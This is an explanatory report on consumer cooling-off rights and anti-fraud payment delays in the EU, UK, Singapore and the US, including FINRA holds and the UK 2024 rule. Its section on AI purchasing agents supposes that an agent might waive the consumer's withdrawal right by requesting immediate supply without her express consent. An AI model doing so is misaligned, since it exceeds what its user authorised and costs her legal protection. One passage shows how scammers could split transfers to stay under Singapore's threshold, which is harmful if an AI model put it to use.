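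The duty extends to sellers outside the EU who direct their business at consumers there, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The duty does not create a right to withdraw where an exception applies, so a shop that sells only made-to-measure curtains doesn't need the button. EU countries were supposed to write the directive into national law by December 19, 2025. Shortly before the June deadline, Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported that France and Germany had done so but Belgium was late.

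The button makes withdrawing easier and leaves a record of the attempt. If more people withdraw now, that would suggest that the effort of withdrawing had been holding some of them back. The button can't help someone who still believes a false sales pitch, because she doesn't want to withdraw. It also doesn't make a fraudulent shop pay refunds.

### Britain's second cooling-off period for subscriptions

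Britain still has rules based on the 2011 directive, including the 14-day cooling-off period, and is adding a second period for subscriptions, where the problem is often that customers have forgotten about the contract. *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts* (2026) estimates that 9.7 million active subscriptions are unwanted and cost consumers £1.6 billion a year. About 3.6 million of them began as free or discounted trials.

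Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a subscriber will have 14 days to cancel after joining, and another 14 days after a free or discounted trial becomes a full-price subscription or a contract renews for a year or more. Although by then she has had plenty of time to calm down and has usually seen what she is paying for, she needs another chance to cancel because the contract continues if she does nothing.

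The seller must tell her about that chance in a separate written notice, according to *Unsubscribe From Confusion* (2026), a guide to the draft rules by the law firm Lewis Silkin. He must send it on the first day of the renewal period, or as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards, and it must give the dates of the period and explain how to cancel. If the notice is defective, the period continues until 14 days after he corrects it, up to a limit of 12 months.

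Businesses warned the government about "binge and cancel" customers, who would watch a streaming service for several days and then ask for nearly all their money back. The government decided to keep the existing waiver for the first cooling-off period, so a subscriber can agree to immediate streaming and lose the right to cancel. It rejected a waiver for the renewal period because it was not convinced that many people would binge after a trial or a year's subscription, and it gave more weight to letting subscribers recover a payment they had not meant to make.

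A subscriber who cancels will pay for what the seller has already supplied. TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* (2026) reports that the government expects sellers of unlimited streaming to calculate this as an average cost per day. Someone who cancels a £120 annual subscription ten days after it renews would pay about £3.29 and get £116.71 back, however many films they had watched.

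Museums and heritage charities feared that visitors would join, see several sold-out exhibitions in two weeks and then cancel. The government agreed to exclude many charitable memberships from the new rules, although existing consumer protections still apply to them. Gyms raised a similar objection but did not get an exclusion. The government said a different method of calculating refunds for subscriptions would leave businesses and consumers with two sets of rules.

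The new rules are due to start on January 1, 2027. The government laid the detailed regulations before Parliament on October 19, 2026, and both Houses have to approve them, as Gowling WLG's *The Countdown Is On* (2026) noted on November 16. On November 19, Lewis Silkin still described them as a draft. The rules cover only contracts made on or after the starting date. A subscription already running in 2025 will not gain a renewal cooling-off period when it renews in 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New UK Subscription Contracts Regime Ready To Go On 1 January 2027* (2026).

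### Who should pay for the right to withdraw?

The gyms and streaming companies were complaining about a cost that economists had already debated for physical goods. In *Cooling-Off Periods in the Consumer Laws of the EC Member States* (2000), Pamaria Rekaiti and Roger Van den Bergh gave three possible economic grounds for a cooling-off period: the buyer may have acted irrationally, the seller may have had a temporary monopoly because no other seller was present, or the buyer may have known much less than the seller about the goods. The first two fit doorstep sales well, and the third is the main argument for a right to return online purchases.

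A hypothetical example shows how a right of withdrawal can raise prices. A shop sells 100 coats online at €100 each and takes in €10,000. The law then gives buyers a right of withdrawal, and 20 of them return their coats. The shop can resell each returned coat for only €70, so it loses €30 per return, or €600 in total. To take in €10,000 again, it must recover the €600 from the 80 coats that buyers keep, which raises the price by €7.50 to €107.50.

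In general, if a share *r* of buyers return the goods and each return costs the seller *d*, the price has to rise by *r* × *d* / (1 − *r*). At a return rate of 40 percent, the same €30 loss would add €20 to the price. This calculation leaves out the cost of handling parcels and assumes the higher price doesn't deter any buyers.

The right can still be worth its cost. Suppose a coat is worth €40 to a disappointed buyer but €70 to the next customer, and returning it costs €5 in postage. The return moves the coat to someone who values it more, for a net gain of €25. The right also makes it less risky to order a coat without trying it on, which may bring the shop customers it would otherwise have lost.

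Other returns are wasteful. If the coat is worth €68 to the buyer, sending it back gains €2 and costs €5 in postage. She will still return it if she can get back the €107.50 she paid, which is much more than the coat is worth to her. She would make a better decision if she bore the whole €30 loss. The shop could then charge €100 and refund €70, and because she would also pay the postage, she would return the coat only if it was worth less than €65 to her.

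Omri Ben-Shahar and Eric Posner, in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (2011), analyze this trade-off between letting buyers learn about goods and protecting sellers from the loss in value. They conclude that a right of withdrawal can make sense as a default for some kinds of sale but should not be compulsory. American shops often accept returns even though no law requires it, which suggests that competition can lead sellers to offer the right where enough customers want it.

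European law divides a returned item's loss of value between the buyer and the shop. If a coat loses €10 in value because the buyer opened the package and tried it on, and another €20 because she wore it outside, she owes the shop €20. The shop bears the other €10, which at a return rate of 20 percent adds €2.50 to the price. The division is sensible in theory, but a shop may find it hard to prove who caused a mark on a sleeve, and arguing over €20 can cost more than giving it up.

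When every buyer has a right of withdrawal, even those who know exactly which coat they want pay part of the cost of other people's returns. Horst Eidenmüller, in *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011), favors letting buyers in distance sales choose whether to have the right. A shop could, for example, offer the coat for €100 without it and for more with it.

That choice could become less useful because buyers who expect to keep the coat will take the cheaper contract, which will raise the return rate among the others. If half of them return their coats, the price with the right has to rise to €130. Some buyers who would gladly have paid €7.50 for the right will then decide that it isn't worth €30. A compulsory right avoids this by making all buyers share the cost.

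The case for letting buyers choose whether to have a right of withdrawal is much weaker in doorstep sales. A salesman who can talk someone into buying an encyclopedia can also talk her into giving up the right to return it, and he can present the lower price as a favor. Because of the hot-cold empathy gap, she will probably expect to want the encyclopedia just as much tomorrow. A compulsory right makes more sense there, even if it isn't worth the added price to someone calmly reordering shoes she already owns.

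### When an AI agent makes the purchase

A consumer who tells an AI agent to buy her a coat may not see the order before the agent places it. The definitions in the directive's text on EUR-Lex don't mention software that buys on someone's behalf. If a court treats the agent's order as hers, the ordinary rules for distance sales would seem to apply. The coat's arrival would alert her to the purchase, and she would then have 14 days to withdraw without having to show that the agent had made a mistake.

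She would have less protection if the agent bought a service or a digital subscription. For those, the 14 days start when the agent makes the contract, and there may be no delivery to alert her to the purchase. The agent might also tick the box to request immediate supply and give up her right to withdraw. The directive requires the consumer's express consent for this, and it is unclear whether a general instruction to the agent would be enough.

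The order itself raises a similar problem. An online seller must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges that she will have to pay. Otherwise, the contract does not bind her. If only the agent clicked the button, she could argue that she never gave that acknowledgment. To avoid the dispute, a seller could ask her to approve the order personally, which would put a delay before the purchase as well as after it.

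## Delays before the money moves: time locks, transfer delays and brokerage holds

An online shopper who has to approve her AI agent's order can stop it by doing nothing. Because the wait comes before the payment, she doesn't have to get her money back from a seller or a thief.

But if the money goes out automatically when the wait ends, a customer who is still deceived loses it. A delay can protect her only if it makes the act impossible, or if somebody else uses the time to check the payment and can refuse it. Bank vaults had the first kind of delay in the 1870s.

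### The cashier who could not open the vault

In the late 1860s, American bank robbers turned from breaking into safes to coercing the people who could open them. *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*, a history of the lock company, describes the "masked robbery", in which, after hours, robbers kidnapped someone who knew the combination and took him to the bank to open the safe. According to a 1938 newspaper article in the archive Papers Past, some gangs first watched the bank to learn who set the combination at closing time. They broke into his home after midnight and, if threats failed, might burn his feet with a lamp. *Short-lived time lock companies*, a history of the trade, recounts that robbers killed some of their victims and shut others in the vault to suffocate.

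James Sargent, a lockmaker in Rochester, New York, first tried requiring two people to open a vault. His 1868 patent application, which the Hagley Museum quotes, described a door with two locks, each with a different combination, so that neither person could open it alone. A gang then had to capture two people instead of one, which made the crime harder but still possible.

A time lock keeps a safe shut for a set period, such as Friday evening to Monday morning. Even someone with the combination can't open the safe in that time, according to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*. James Sargent's time lock therefore left robbers with no reason to take prisoners at night. He built it from lock parts and two kitchen clocks and fitted it to a bank vault in Morrison, Illinois, on May 26, 1874, according to *The Origins of the S&G Time Lock*, a page from the safe seller Safeguard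 Safes.

A cashier with a gun to his head therefore had nothing to give the robbers. He didn't have to stay calm or outwit anyone. But robbers who didn't know about the lock would still break into his house, so banks advertised their time locks prominently. Senator Moss hoped cooling-off laws would discourage salesmen in much the same way.

A time lock could not be opened early even in an emergency, and some owners worried at first about losing access to their own property. MCAAD's *In the Vault* describes one such lockout at National Savings & Trust, a Washington bank whose vault failed to open on schedule with $100 million of assets inside. The bank's leaders suspected the custodian had set the weekend schedule wrongly, but he was in the hospital after a heart attack. The bank had to draw money from a competitor while ten men worked for 15 hours to break in.

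The article in Papers Past reports that robbers adapted too, and began blowing safes open with dynamite, which didn't require a cashier. A night lock also couldn't help during business hours, when staff left the safe unlocked. *Time-lock attachment*, a patent for a daytime device, proposed keeping the day's cash on the counter and the reserve in a safe that took perhaps half an hour to open. Even a cashier who cooperated fully would be unable to produce the reserve before the robber had to leave.

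It is hard to say how much timed safes reduce robbery, because researchers who studied shop robberies tested the safes together with other changes, such as better lighting and staff training.

The time lock also had an advantage over payment delays because the cashier wanted the robbery to fail. Carol Ann Moritz, by contrast, wanted her transfer to go through because she thought she was helping the FBI. Someone in her position may look for a way around a delay or wait for it to end. The fraudster can also wait and call back the next day, while a robber who stands in a bank for half an hour risks arrest.

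### Singapore's 12-hour wait for a new token

In January 2022, after scammers used a wave of text messages to trick bank customers into giving away their login details, Singapore's banks agreed to several new delays. The country's financial regulator and its banking association announced that a new digital token would take at least 12 hours to start working (MAS and ABS, 2022). A digital token is software on a customer's phone for approving transactions. A thief who has a customer's login details can try to set up a token on his own phone and then approve his own transfers.

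The wait helps only if the real customer hears about the new token. If the thief could first replace her phone number with his, he would receive the bank's alerts himself. The same announcement therefore told banks to delay changes to a customer's phone number or email address, and to notify her of each request at her existing number or address.

This blanket delay also holds up honest customers who have just bought a phone. The authorities now require the delay under the Shared Responsibility Framework, 2024 guidelines on banks' duties in phishing scams, according to The Straits Times' *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for adding new payees*. Three large banks have gone further and made customers wait 12 hours before paying a new recipient or raising their transfer limits. OCBC has done so since 2022, UOB since December 2024 and DBS since March 2026.

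A delay with an alert works best against a thief who acts without the customer, because the customer sees a request she didn't make and can report it. In authorized push payment fraud, she added the new recipient herself, so she learns nothing from the alert. The Straits Times' *'They said I had to appear in court'* reports that victims made the transfers themselves in 81.8 percent of the scams recorded in Singapore in 2025.

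Phishing continued after the token delay began, and losses rose from S$13 million in the first half of 2024 to S$30.4 million in the first half of 2025. But the police told The Straits Times that most cases involved card payments, in which victims entered their card details and authentication codes to make what looked like a purchase. The thief didn't need a new token, so the delay didn't apply to these cases, and the rise in losses isn't evidence that it failed.

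### Singapore's 24-hour hold on emptying accounts

Since October 15, 2025, Singapore's seven largest retail banks have also slowed transfers that customers order themselves. The rule, described in ABS's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), covers personal accounts with at least S$50,000. If a digital transfer would bring the total leaving such an account within 24 hours to more than half of its balance, the bank must either reject that transfer and any that follow or hold them for 24 hours.

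The rule is meant for cases like that of a woman whom The Straits Times calls June. In February 2025, a caller who claimed to work for Citibank connected her to someone posing as a police officer, who accused her of money laundering. The scammers told her to move at least 80 percent of her money to a new account for safekeeping. She had sent about half of that from her DBS account when DBS phoned and stopped her from sending the rest. The episode lasted three to four hours.

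If June had S$100,000 in one account, the new rule would have allowed her first transfer of S$40,000, because it was less than half the balance. The second S$40,000 would have raised the total to 80 percent, so the bank would have held or rejected it. The rule would have stopped the same transfer that the telephone call stopped, without anyone at the bank having to become suspicious.

The call, though, told June that she was being cheated, which a delay alone can't do. A bank that holds a transfer tells the customer at once and explains how to cancel, then releases the money after 24 hours if she does nothing. ABS calls this period a "cognitive break", meant to give her time to realize the truth. She may do so if she talks to a friend that evening. But if the scammer keeps her on the phone and tells her to expect a delay, the payment still goes through a day later.

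OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* says customers can't opt out of the hold. They also can't approve a recipient in advance. These rules prevent a scammer from removing the hold before he asks for the money. But a customer with an urgent payment can have it released early by verifying it with the bank, such as at a branch or by telephone. A victim who believes her money is in danger will think her payment is urgent, so this exception is safe only if the bank's staff ask questions that the scammer hasn't prepared her for.

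The fixed threshold also lets a patient criminal work around the rule. Suppose he persuades a customer to send exactly half of a S$100,000 balance and, more than a day later, half of the remaining S$50,000. Neither transfer takes more than half, and the S$25,000 left is too small for the rule to cover. Banks have other checks that may catch him. But many investment and job scams already use a series of smaller transfers, according to CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026).

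ABS's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) explains that a lower minimum balance could set off too many false alerts and inconvenience most customers. The rule exempts recurring payments and bills for the same reason. One customer, Tan Peng Boon, asked the banks to exempt transfers to people's own accounts elsewhere as well. In a reply carried by Mondo Visione, the association and the regulator defended the hold as a chance to reconsider large payments. ABS says these transfers aren't exempt because the sending bank can't see who owns the receiving account. A scammer might also tell his victim that the "safe" account is in her own name.

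It is too early to say how effective the hold has been. CNA's *Overall scam cases, losses in Singapore fall in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that scam losses fell by 17.9 percent from a year earlier, to S$410.6 million. But losses had already fallen by 12.6 percent in the first half of 2025, before the industry-wide rule began, and the police and banks were taking other measures.

The figures for particular scams are more suggestive. In scams like June's, where criminals pose as officials, the average loss per case fell from about S$75,000 to about S$67,000, while in investment scams it rose from about S$66,000 to about S$75,000. A hold on sudden, large transfers should help more with the first kind than the second, but averages can change for many reasons. The police also report that scammers who pose as officials still make victims deposit cash at machines or hand it over in person,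 which the hold doesn't cover.

Singapore's authorities have not said how many legitimate payments banks hold for each scam they stop. The government's *Written Reply to Singapore Parliamentary Questions*, published by Mondo Visione, says only that a "substantial number" of flagged transactions turn out to be legitimate.

### FINRA Rule 2165: a hold for older investors

American brokerage firms can delay payments for much longer, but only if they suspect something. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), writes rules for these firms. Its Rule 2165, which allows these delays, took effect on February 5, 2018, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* (2017).

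The rule protects everyone aged 65 or older, and younger adults if the firm reasonably believes that a mental or physical impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. A firm may place a hold if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting such a customer financially, has done so, or has tried or will try to. Besides fraud by strangers, exploitation includes cases where a guardian, or someone with a power of attorney, uses deception or intimidation to take control of the customer's money, as Moore & Van Allen's *FINRA’s Expansion of Safeguards to Prevent the Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* explains.

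FINRA Rule 2165 at first let a firm hold only money or securities leaving an account. If a fraudster told a retired man to sell his shares and hand over the proceeds, the firm could hold the payment but not the sale. FINRA extended the rule to trades in March 2022, as JD Supra's *FINRA Amends Rule 2165* (2022) reports. A firm can now hold the sale too, before the customer gives up investments he may have meant to keep for years.

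FINRA's rule lets firms place holds but doesn't require them to. It is a safe harbor, meaning that it protects firms that follow its conditions from certain other FINRA rules they might otherwise break by delaying a customer's order. Only someone in a supervisory, compliance or legal role can decide to place a hold, and the firm's written procedures must list the job titles of those who may do so. A broker therefore can't use the safe harbor on his own to stop a client from moving her money to a competitor.

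Suppose a 72-year-old widow asks her broker to send $200,000 to a man she met online. If the firm places a hold, it must immediately begin an internal review, as Kaplan Financial's *FINRA Rule 2165 and Update to Rule 4512 to Protect Seniors* notes. Within two business days it must tell everyone authorized to trade on the account, including the widow, and her trusted contact, if she has named one. It doesn't have to notify anyone it can't reach or suspects of taking part in the exploitation.

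The first hold lasts up to 15 business days, and the firm can extend it to 25. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), the firm can add another 30 business days if it has reported the case to a state authority or a court and still believes that someone is exploiting the customer, for a total of 55 business days, or about eleven weeks. The authority or court can end the hold early, and a state agency can ask the firm to continue it beyond the limit.

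A one-day delay would probably do little for the widow or other victims of romance scams. A delay of several weeks gives the firm time to ask what she knows about the man, compare her answers with other scams and involve Adult Protective Services, the state and local agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults.

### The trusted contact

A separate rule requires brokerage firms to try to get the name of a trusted contact whenever an individual opens an account, whatever the customer's age. The contact, perhaps a daughter or an old friend, has no power over the account but can tell the firm, for example, that nobody in the family has met the customer's new adviser or that the customer has recently become confused.

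The customer chooses this person while she is calm, before a fraudster can turn her against outsiders, as Charlotte Tripp's caller tried to do by warning her about the bank tellers. If the brokerage firm later suspects fraud, it can contact the person she chose, such as her daughter, without first getting her agreement again. But the daughter may believe the same story as her mother, or may be the one taking the money. In the second case, FINRA's exception for suspects helps only if the firm suspects the daughter.

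Many investors haven't named a trusted contact for their firm to call. In a 2024 survey that FINRA cites, 42 percent said they had, up from 38 percent in 2021. Among those who hadn't, 81 percent didn't recall a firm ever asking them to, and 49 percent said they would be willing to name someone. FINRA has proposed letting firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact" and customers name one person for all their accounts.

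### The changes proposed in 2026

FINRA has also asked the SEC to let firms hold an older customer's money for longer. Its August 2026 proposal would allow three further extensions of 30 business days each under Rule 2165, raising the maximum hold from 55 to 145 business days, or about 29 weeks (FINRA, 2026).

FINRA justifies this change mainly by how long investigations take. In its 2020 survey of brokerage firms, 53 percent had been unable to resolve some matter within 25 business days. It estimates from the same survey that about 28 percent of firms had cases that took longer than 50. The association that represents Adult Protective Services says some investigations take more than a year, so even the longer limit would sometimes be too short.

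These figures measure how long the cases lasted, not how much money the holds saved. In 2020, FINRA reviewed its protections for older investors and found them helpful and effective, but the review relied on feedback from people involved and didn't compare customers with and without holds.

Under the proposal, a firm could extend a hold past day 55 only if, each time, it had asked the authority about the case, received no answer, and still believed that the exploitation was continuing. A customer could lose access to her money for months because an overworked agency hadn't replied. FINRA would require the firm to tell her why the hold was continuing and how to contact the firm, but the firm would still decide whether to extend it. The American Securities Association, a trade body, has warned against turning temporary holds into freezes, as InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association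 urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* reports.

FINRA accepts that holds can make customers miss investments or resent the loss of control, and that some may move their money elsewhere. It says it can't estimate how large these effects would be. A related proposal would limit the harm from a hold on a whole account by requiring the firm to keep letting legitimate payments through, such as regular bills.

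The other main proposal, a new Rule 2166, would let firms delay a payment or trade for a customer of any age if they reasonably believed fraud was involved. FINRA calls this shorter delay a "speed bump". Firms would use it to talk to the customer away from the fraudster, explain the particular scam and try to persuade them not to go ahead. These customers often have no agency like Adult Protective Services to investigate for them, which is one reason FINRA didn't extend the longer holds to everyone.

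In January 2026, FINRA suggested a limit of five business days. It had considered ten, which would give firms more time to investigate and perhaps to meet the customer, but thought the longer wait could cost investors more and intrude further on their choices. Firms and advocacy groups asked for more time. For example, the industry group FSI (2026) recommended seven to ten days. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that FINRA then adopted the ten-day limit in its August filing. The public had until September 30 to send comments to the SEC.

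Some firms already delay suspicious payments under their contracts with customers, sometimes for longer than five days, and the proposed rule wouldn't stop them. A firm would have to keep a delay within ten business days to qualify for the safe harbor, but a firm relying on its contract could still hold a customer's money for longer.

### A House bill on checks and wires

Brokerage holds keep money from leaving a customer's account. On June 18, 2026, Representative Young Kim introduced a House bill that would let banks hold suspicious checks and wire transfers longer while they investigate. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026) reports her complaint that current law requires banks to release funds by a deadline even when the transaction looks suspicious.

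The deadline matters in a common fraud in which a criminal sends someone a fake check for $3,000, asks him to deposit it and has him send $2,500 of it to a supposed supplier. The bank makes the money available before it learns that the check is worthless, and the customer then owes the bank what he has spent. A longer hold on the check would make it harder for him to send the $2,500, even if he suspected nothing. A hold on incoming wires could also help people like Moritz, who wired $135,000, by keeping the money at the bank that receives it.

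But an honest customer may need a deposited paycheck for rent, and the deadline limits how long the bank can make him wait. A mistaken hold would harm him, while the bank would gain some protection from bad checks. In a Federal Reserve survey of more than 400 financial institutions that PYMNTS cites, 63 percent reported attempted check fraud and 31 percent reported losses from it.

### Blanket and triggered delays compared

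| Delay | Blanket or triggered? | How long? | What if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank time lock | Blanket | Until the set opening time | The safe can be opened with the combination |
| New digital token in Singapore | Blanket | At least 12 hours | The token starts working |
| Emptying account in Singapore | Triggered by a fixed threshold | 24 hours, unless the bank rejects the transfer | The bank sends the money |
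| FINRA Rule 2165 | Triggered by a firm's reasonable belief | Up to 55 business days, or longer at an authority's request | The hold expires |
| Proposed FINRA Rule 2166 | Triggered by a firm's reasonable belief | Up to 10 business days | The delay expires |

A blanket delay doesn't require anyone to detect fraud, but it slows every transfer. Suppose customers order a million transfers, of which 100 are fraudulent. A blanket delay holds all 100, along with 999,900 honest ones, or nearly 10,000 honest transfers for each fraudulent one. Now suppose the bank delays only the transfers its detection system flags, and the system flags 60 of the fraudulent transfers and one in every thousand honest ones. The bank then holds about 1,000 honest transfers, or about 17 for each fraudulent one it holds, but it misses 40 fraudulent transfers.

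Victims may still let a fraudulent transfer go through after a delay. If a general notice leads one victim in five to cancel, the blanket delay stops 20 of the 100 frauds. A bank that holds only suspicious transfers has fewer customers to contact, so it can call each one and explain what looks wrong. If half of the 60 victims it calls then cancel, the bank stops 30 frauds, even though it missed 40. If only one in five cancels, it stops 12. With these detection rates, the triggered delay stops more fraud than the blanket delay whenever the bank persuades more than a third of the victims it calls.

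The figures are invented, but they show why better detection isn't enough if the bank sends a vague warning. They also assume that the firm uses the triggered delay. A firm may decide not to question a wealthy client for fear of losing her, and Rule 2165 allows this. A time lock doesn't depend on the manager's opinion of the customer, because it closes every night.

Honest people can also plan for a blanket delay. Someone who knows that a new recipient means a 12-hour wait can add the seller's account the day before she buys a car. She can't plan for a hold that applies only if an employee or a computer flags her payment. Singapore's banks advise customers to allow extra time for urgent payments, which is possible only because the banks have published the threshold.

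Scammers can read the same announcement and keep each transfer below the limit. They find it harder to plan around a bank that doesn't reveal what triggers its suspicion, though they can prepare the victim for its questions. A bank can combine the two kinds of delay, with a short wait for every new recipient and a longer hold when it has evidence of fraud. The 2024 British rule bases delays on suspicion, but it covers bank customers of all ages and gives the bank only a few days to investigate.

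## The UK payment-delay rule of 2024, step by step

Before the British rule took effect on October 30, 2024, banks had even less time. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) normally required a bank to get a customer's payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. A bank that wanted to refuse the payment had to do so by the same deadline, and the courts interpreted its duty to pay strictly.

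### Philipp v Barclays and the duty to pay

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled on a case involving a fraud much like the one that caught Carol Ann Moritz. In February 2018 a caller told Dr. Robin Philipp that he worked for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, and was investigating fraud at a bank and at the firm that held Philipp's savings. He convinced Philipp and his wife, Fiona, that they had to move their money to "safe accounts". At the caller's urging, they refused to cooperate with a police officer who visited to warn them.

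On March 10 and 13, Mrs. Philipp went to a Barclays branch and ordered transfers of £400,000 and £300,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays called her before each transfer to ask whether she wanted to go ahead, and she said yes. The couple lost most of their life savings.

Mrs. Philipp sued, arguing that a bank must not carry out an order if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is defrauding the customer. The court unanimously disagreed. It held that a bank must promptly carry out a clear order from a customer who has the money, whether or not the payment is wise. The court's summary, *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), adds that a bank that refuses such an order breaks its contract unless the contract expressly allows the refusal.

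Earlier cases had required banks to check suspicious orders from a customer's agent, such as an employee who signs a company's checks. The court explained that an agent has no authority to cheat the customer, so the bank may be paying out money without a valid order. Mrs. Philipp had given her orders herself, so this reasoning did not apply to her. The court let her pursue only a narrower claim, that Barclays had been too slow to try to recover the money.

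Barclays did stop a third transfer. The police contacted the bank on Friday, March 16, and it froze the account at once. On Monday Mrs. Philipp tried to send another £250,000. When she learned of the block, she and her husband phoned the fraud department and claimed, at the fraudster's request, that they would lose a contract unless they paid that day. The bank kept the block. The couple accepted that they had been defrauded only on March 26, after a third visit from the police.

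### Why reimbursement made banks want more time

The Supreme Court said that Parliament and the regulators should decide who bears such losses. Parliament had just done so in a law passed in June 2023, which required the Payment Systems Regulator to make payment providers reimburse victims of APP fraud. Until then, only ten providers had agreed to do this, under a voluntary code. The new scheme began on October 7, 2024, and protects consumers, charities and very small businesses who pay through Faster Payments, the near-instant British transfer system that carries 98 percent of APP fraud. It would not have helped the Philipps, because it excludes international payments.

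The sending and receiving providers normally split the cost of reimbursement equally. If a customer sends £8,000 to a fraudster, her bank and the fraudster's bank each pay about £4,000. They may pay slightly less if the victim has to bear an excess, which can be up to £100. Under the old law, a bank that had merely followed her order might have lost nothing.

The government estimated that the longer delay would mainly benefit payment providers. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which independently checks such estimates, reviewed them in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Of the expected net benefit of £87.7 million, £86.3 million was reimbursement that providers would no longer have to pay, and £1.4 million was excess charges that customers would avoid. Customers' share is small because the reimbursement scheme would already have repaid most of their losses, and the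 estimate doesn't assign a monetary value to their distress.

HM Treasury, the finance ministry, had intended reimbursement and the longer payment delay to start on the same day, according to its March 2024 policy note, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. The delay instead took effect about three weeks after reimbursement began.

### From a Thursday order to a Wednesday deadline

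Suppose a customer uses her banking app at 10:00 on a Thursday to send £8,000 to someone she has never paid before. HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* added the conditions under which her bank may hold the payment beyond Friday.

The rule covers payments in sterling that the customer has authorized and that stay within the United Kingdom, so it wouldn't cover Mrs. Philipp's transfers to the Emirates. It also doesn't cover payments that the recipient initiates, such as card payments.

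By the end of Friday, the bank must have "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the customer placed the order because of fraud or dishonesty by somebody else. The FCA explains the test in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (FG24/6, 2024). The bank needs facts, not just speculation, but it doesn't have to know that fraud occurred. A report that the receiving account took money from two scam victims that week would probably be enough. If the report reaches the bank on Monday, it comes too late to justify a longer delay.

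The words "somebody else" matter because a customer may be the criminal. If the bank suspects that she is moving stolen money out of her own account, it can't use this rule and must instead follow the laws against money laundering. If it starts to suspect her only after delaying the payment, the FCA says it should not share its concerns with her.

The bank may use the delay only to contact the customer or a relevant third party, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and find out whether it should make the payment. It can't hold the £8,000 just to give her time to calm down, as banks in Singapore can. If she shows on Friday afternoon that she is paying a builder whose work she has inspected, the bank must release the money then. The FCA rules out a policy of waiting until the last day.

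The bank must also tell her, by the end of Friday and sooner if possible, that it has delayed the payment, why, and what she can do to help it decide. The FCA expects the bank to explain the risk it has identified, including the grounds for its suspicion, unless the law forbids this. She should therefore learn more than Parminder did from his bank's general warning.

If the bank is still making inquiries, it has until the end of the following Wednesday to pay or refuse.

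| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 10:00 | The bank receives the order |
| End of Friday | The bank must have its grounds for suspicion and have notified the customer, or else pay or refuse |
| Monday and Tuesday | The bank continues its inquiries, and pays as soon as they show that it should |
| End of Wednesday | The bank must pay or refuse |

These dates count Monday to Friday as business days and assume no public holiday.

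### Why "72 hours" and "four business days" mean the same limit

HM Treasury describes the maximum delay in two ways. Its policy note allowed up to four business days from receipt of the order, while its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) describes a "further 72 hours" on top of the usual deadline.

In the example, the usual deadline is the end of Friday. The rule adds Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, which make 72 hours if each business day counts as 24. The other description starts from the order, so it includes Friday too. Under both descriptions, the extended deadline is Wednesday.

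The extra time in this example runs from the end of Friday to the end of Wednesday, which is five days rather than 72 hours. The customer may wait more than six days after placing her order. If she had placed it on a Monday, the deadline would have moved by exactly 72 hours, from the end of Tuesday to the end of Friday. The law defines the limit as the end of the fourth business day, not as a number of hours.

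HM Treasury considered only this proposal and leaving the law as it was, so the official estimates give little reason to think that three extra business days work better than two or ten. The RPC suggested that the Treasury should have discussed other lengths of delay.

The Philipps' third transfer suggests that even the full delay can be too short. If they had ordered a payment within Britain on Monday, March 19, and Barclays had held it under the 2024 rule, the bank would have had to pay or refuse by the end of Friday, March 23. The couple were still deceived then and did not accept the truth until three days later. The delay would have saved their money only if Barclays had refused the payment.

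### What a bank owes for a mistaken delay

During the delay, the money stays in the customer's account and keeps earning any interest due, but she can't spend it. The bank must cover any interest or charges she incurs because of the delay, whether it eventually makes the payment or refuses it. For example, if it holds a payment to her credit card company, it owes her the late fee and the extra interest.

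The bank does not have to compensate the customer for a lost opportunity. If she was buying shares and their price rises before the bank releases her money, she bears the difference. Payment providers had asked about such losses, and HM Treasury confirmed that the rule excludes them.

HM Treasury expects this liability to make banks careful about delaying payments, but the sums may be too small to do so. Suppose that mistakenly holding an £8,000 payment costs the bank a £12 late fee, while letting a fraudulent one through costs it £4,000. If a hold always stopped the fraud and inquiries cost nothing, the bank would save money by holding such payments even if only one in 300 was fraudulent. In practice, inquiries cost money and annoyed customers may leave, but honest customers still depend heavily on the requirement for reasonable grounds to protect them from needless delays.

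### The choices the FCA made in its guidance

The FCA consulted on its guidance in September 2024 and published the final version on November 22, three weeks after the rule took effect. It received 23 written responses, many about how much freedom banks should have.

The FCA said in its consultation paper, *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024), that banks don't have to use the power to delay payments. A bank that finds a payment suspicious can still make it by the end of the next business day, although it may then have to reimburse the customer. HM Treasury expected providers to delay payments only when they gained from doing so.

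Most respondents who commented on the draft guidance's list of risk factors wanted it changed or removed, because fraudsters would adopt new methods and banks might feel they had to delay any payment that matched an item. Others wanted to keep it to protect honest customers. The FCA removed the list and referred banks to services that share current information about fraud.

The FCA also said that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. Someone with very regular habits may buy a car or lend money to her son, and many people's spending follows no pattern. An unusual payment gives the bank a reason to look further, but the bank needs more evidence before it can use the longer delay, such as a story from the customer that matches a known scam.

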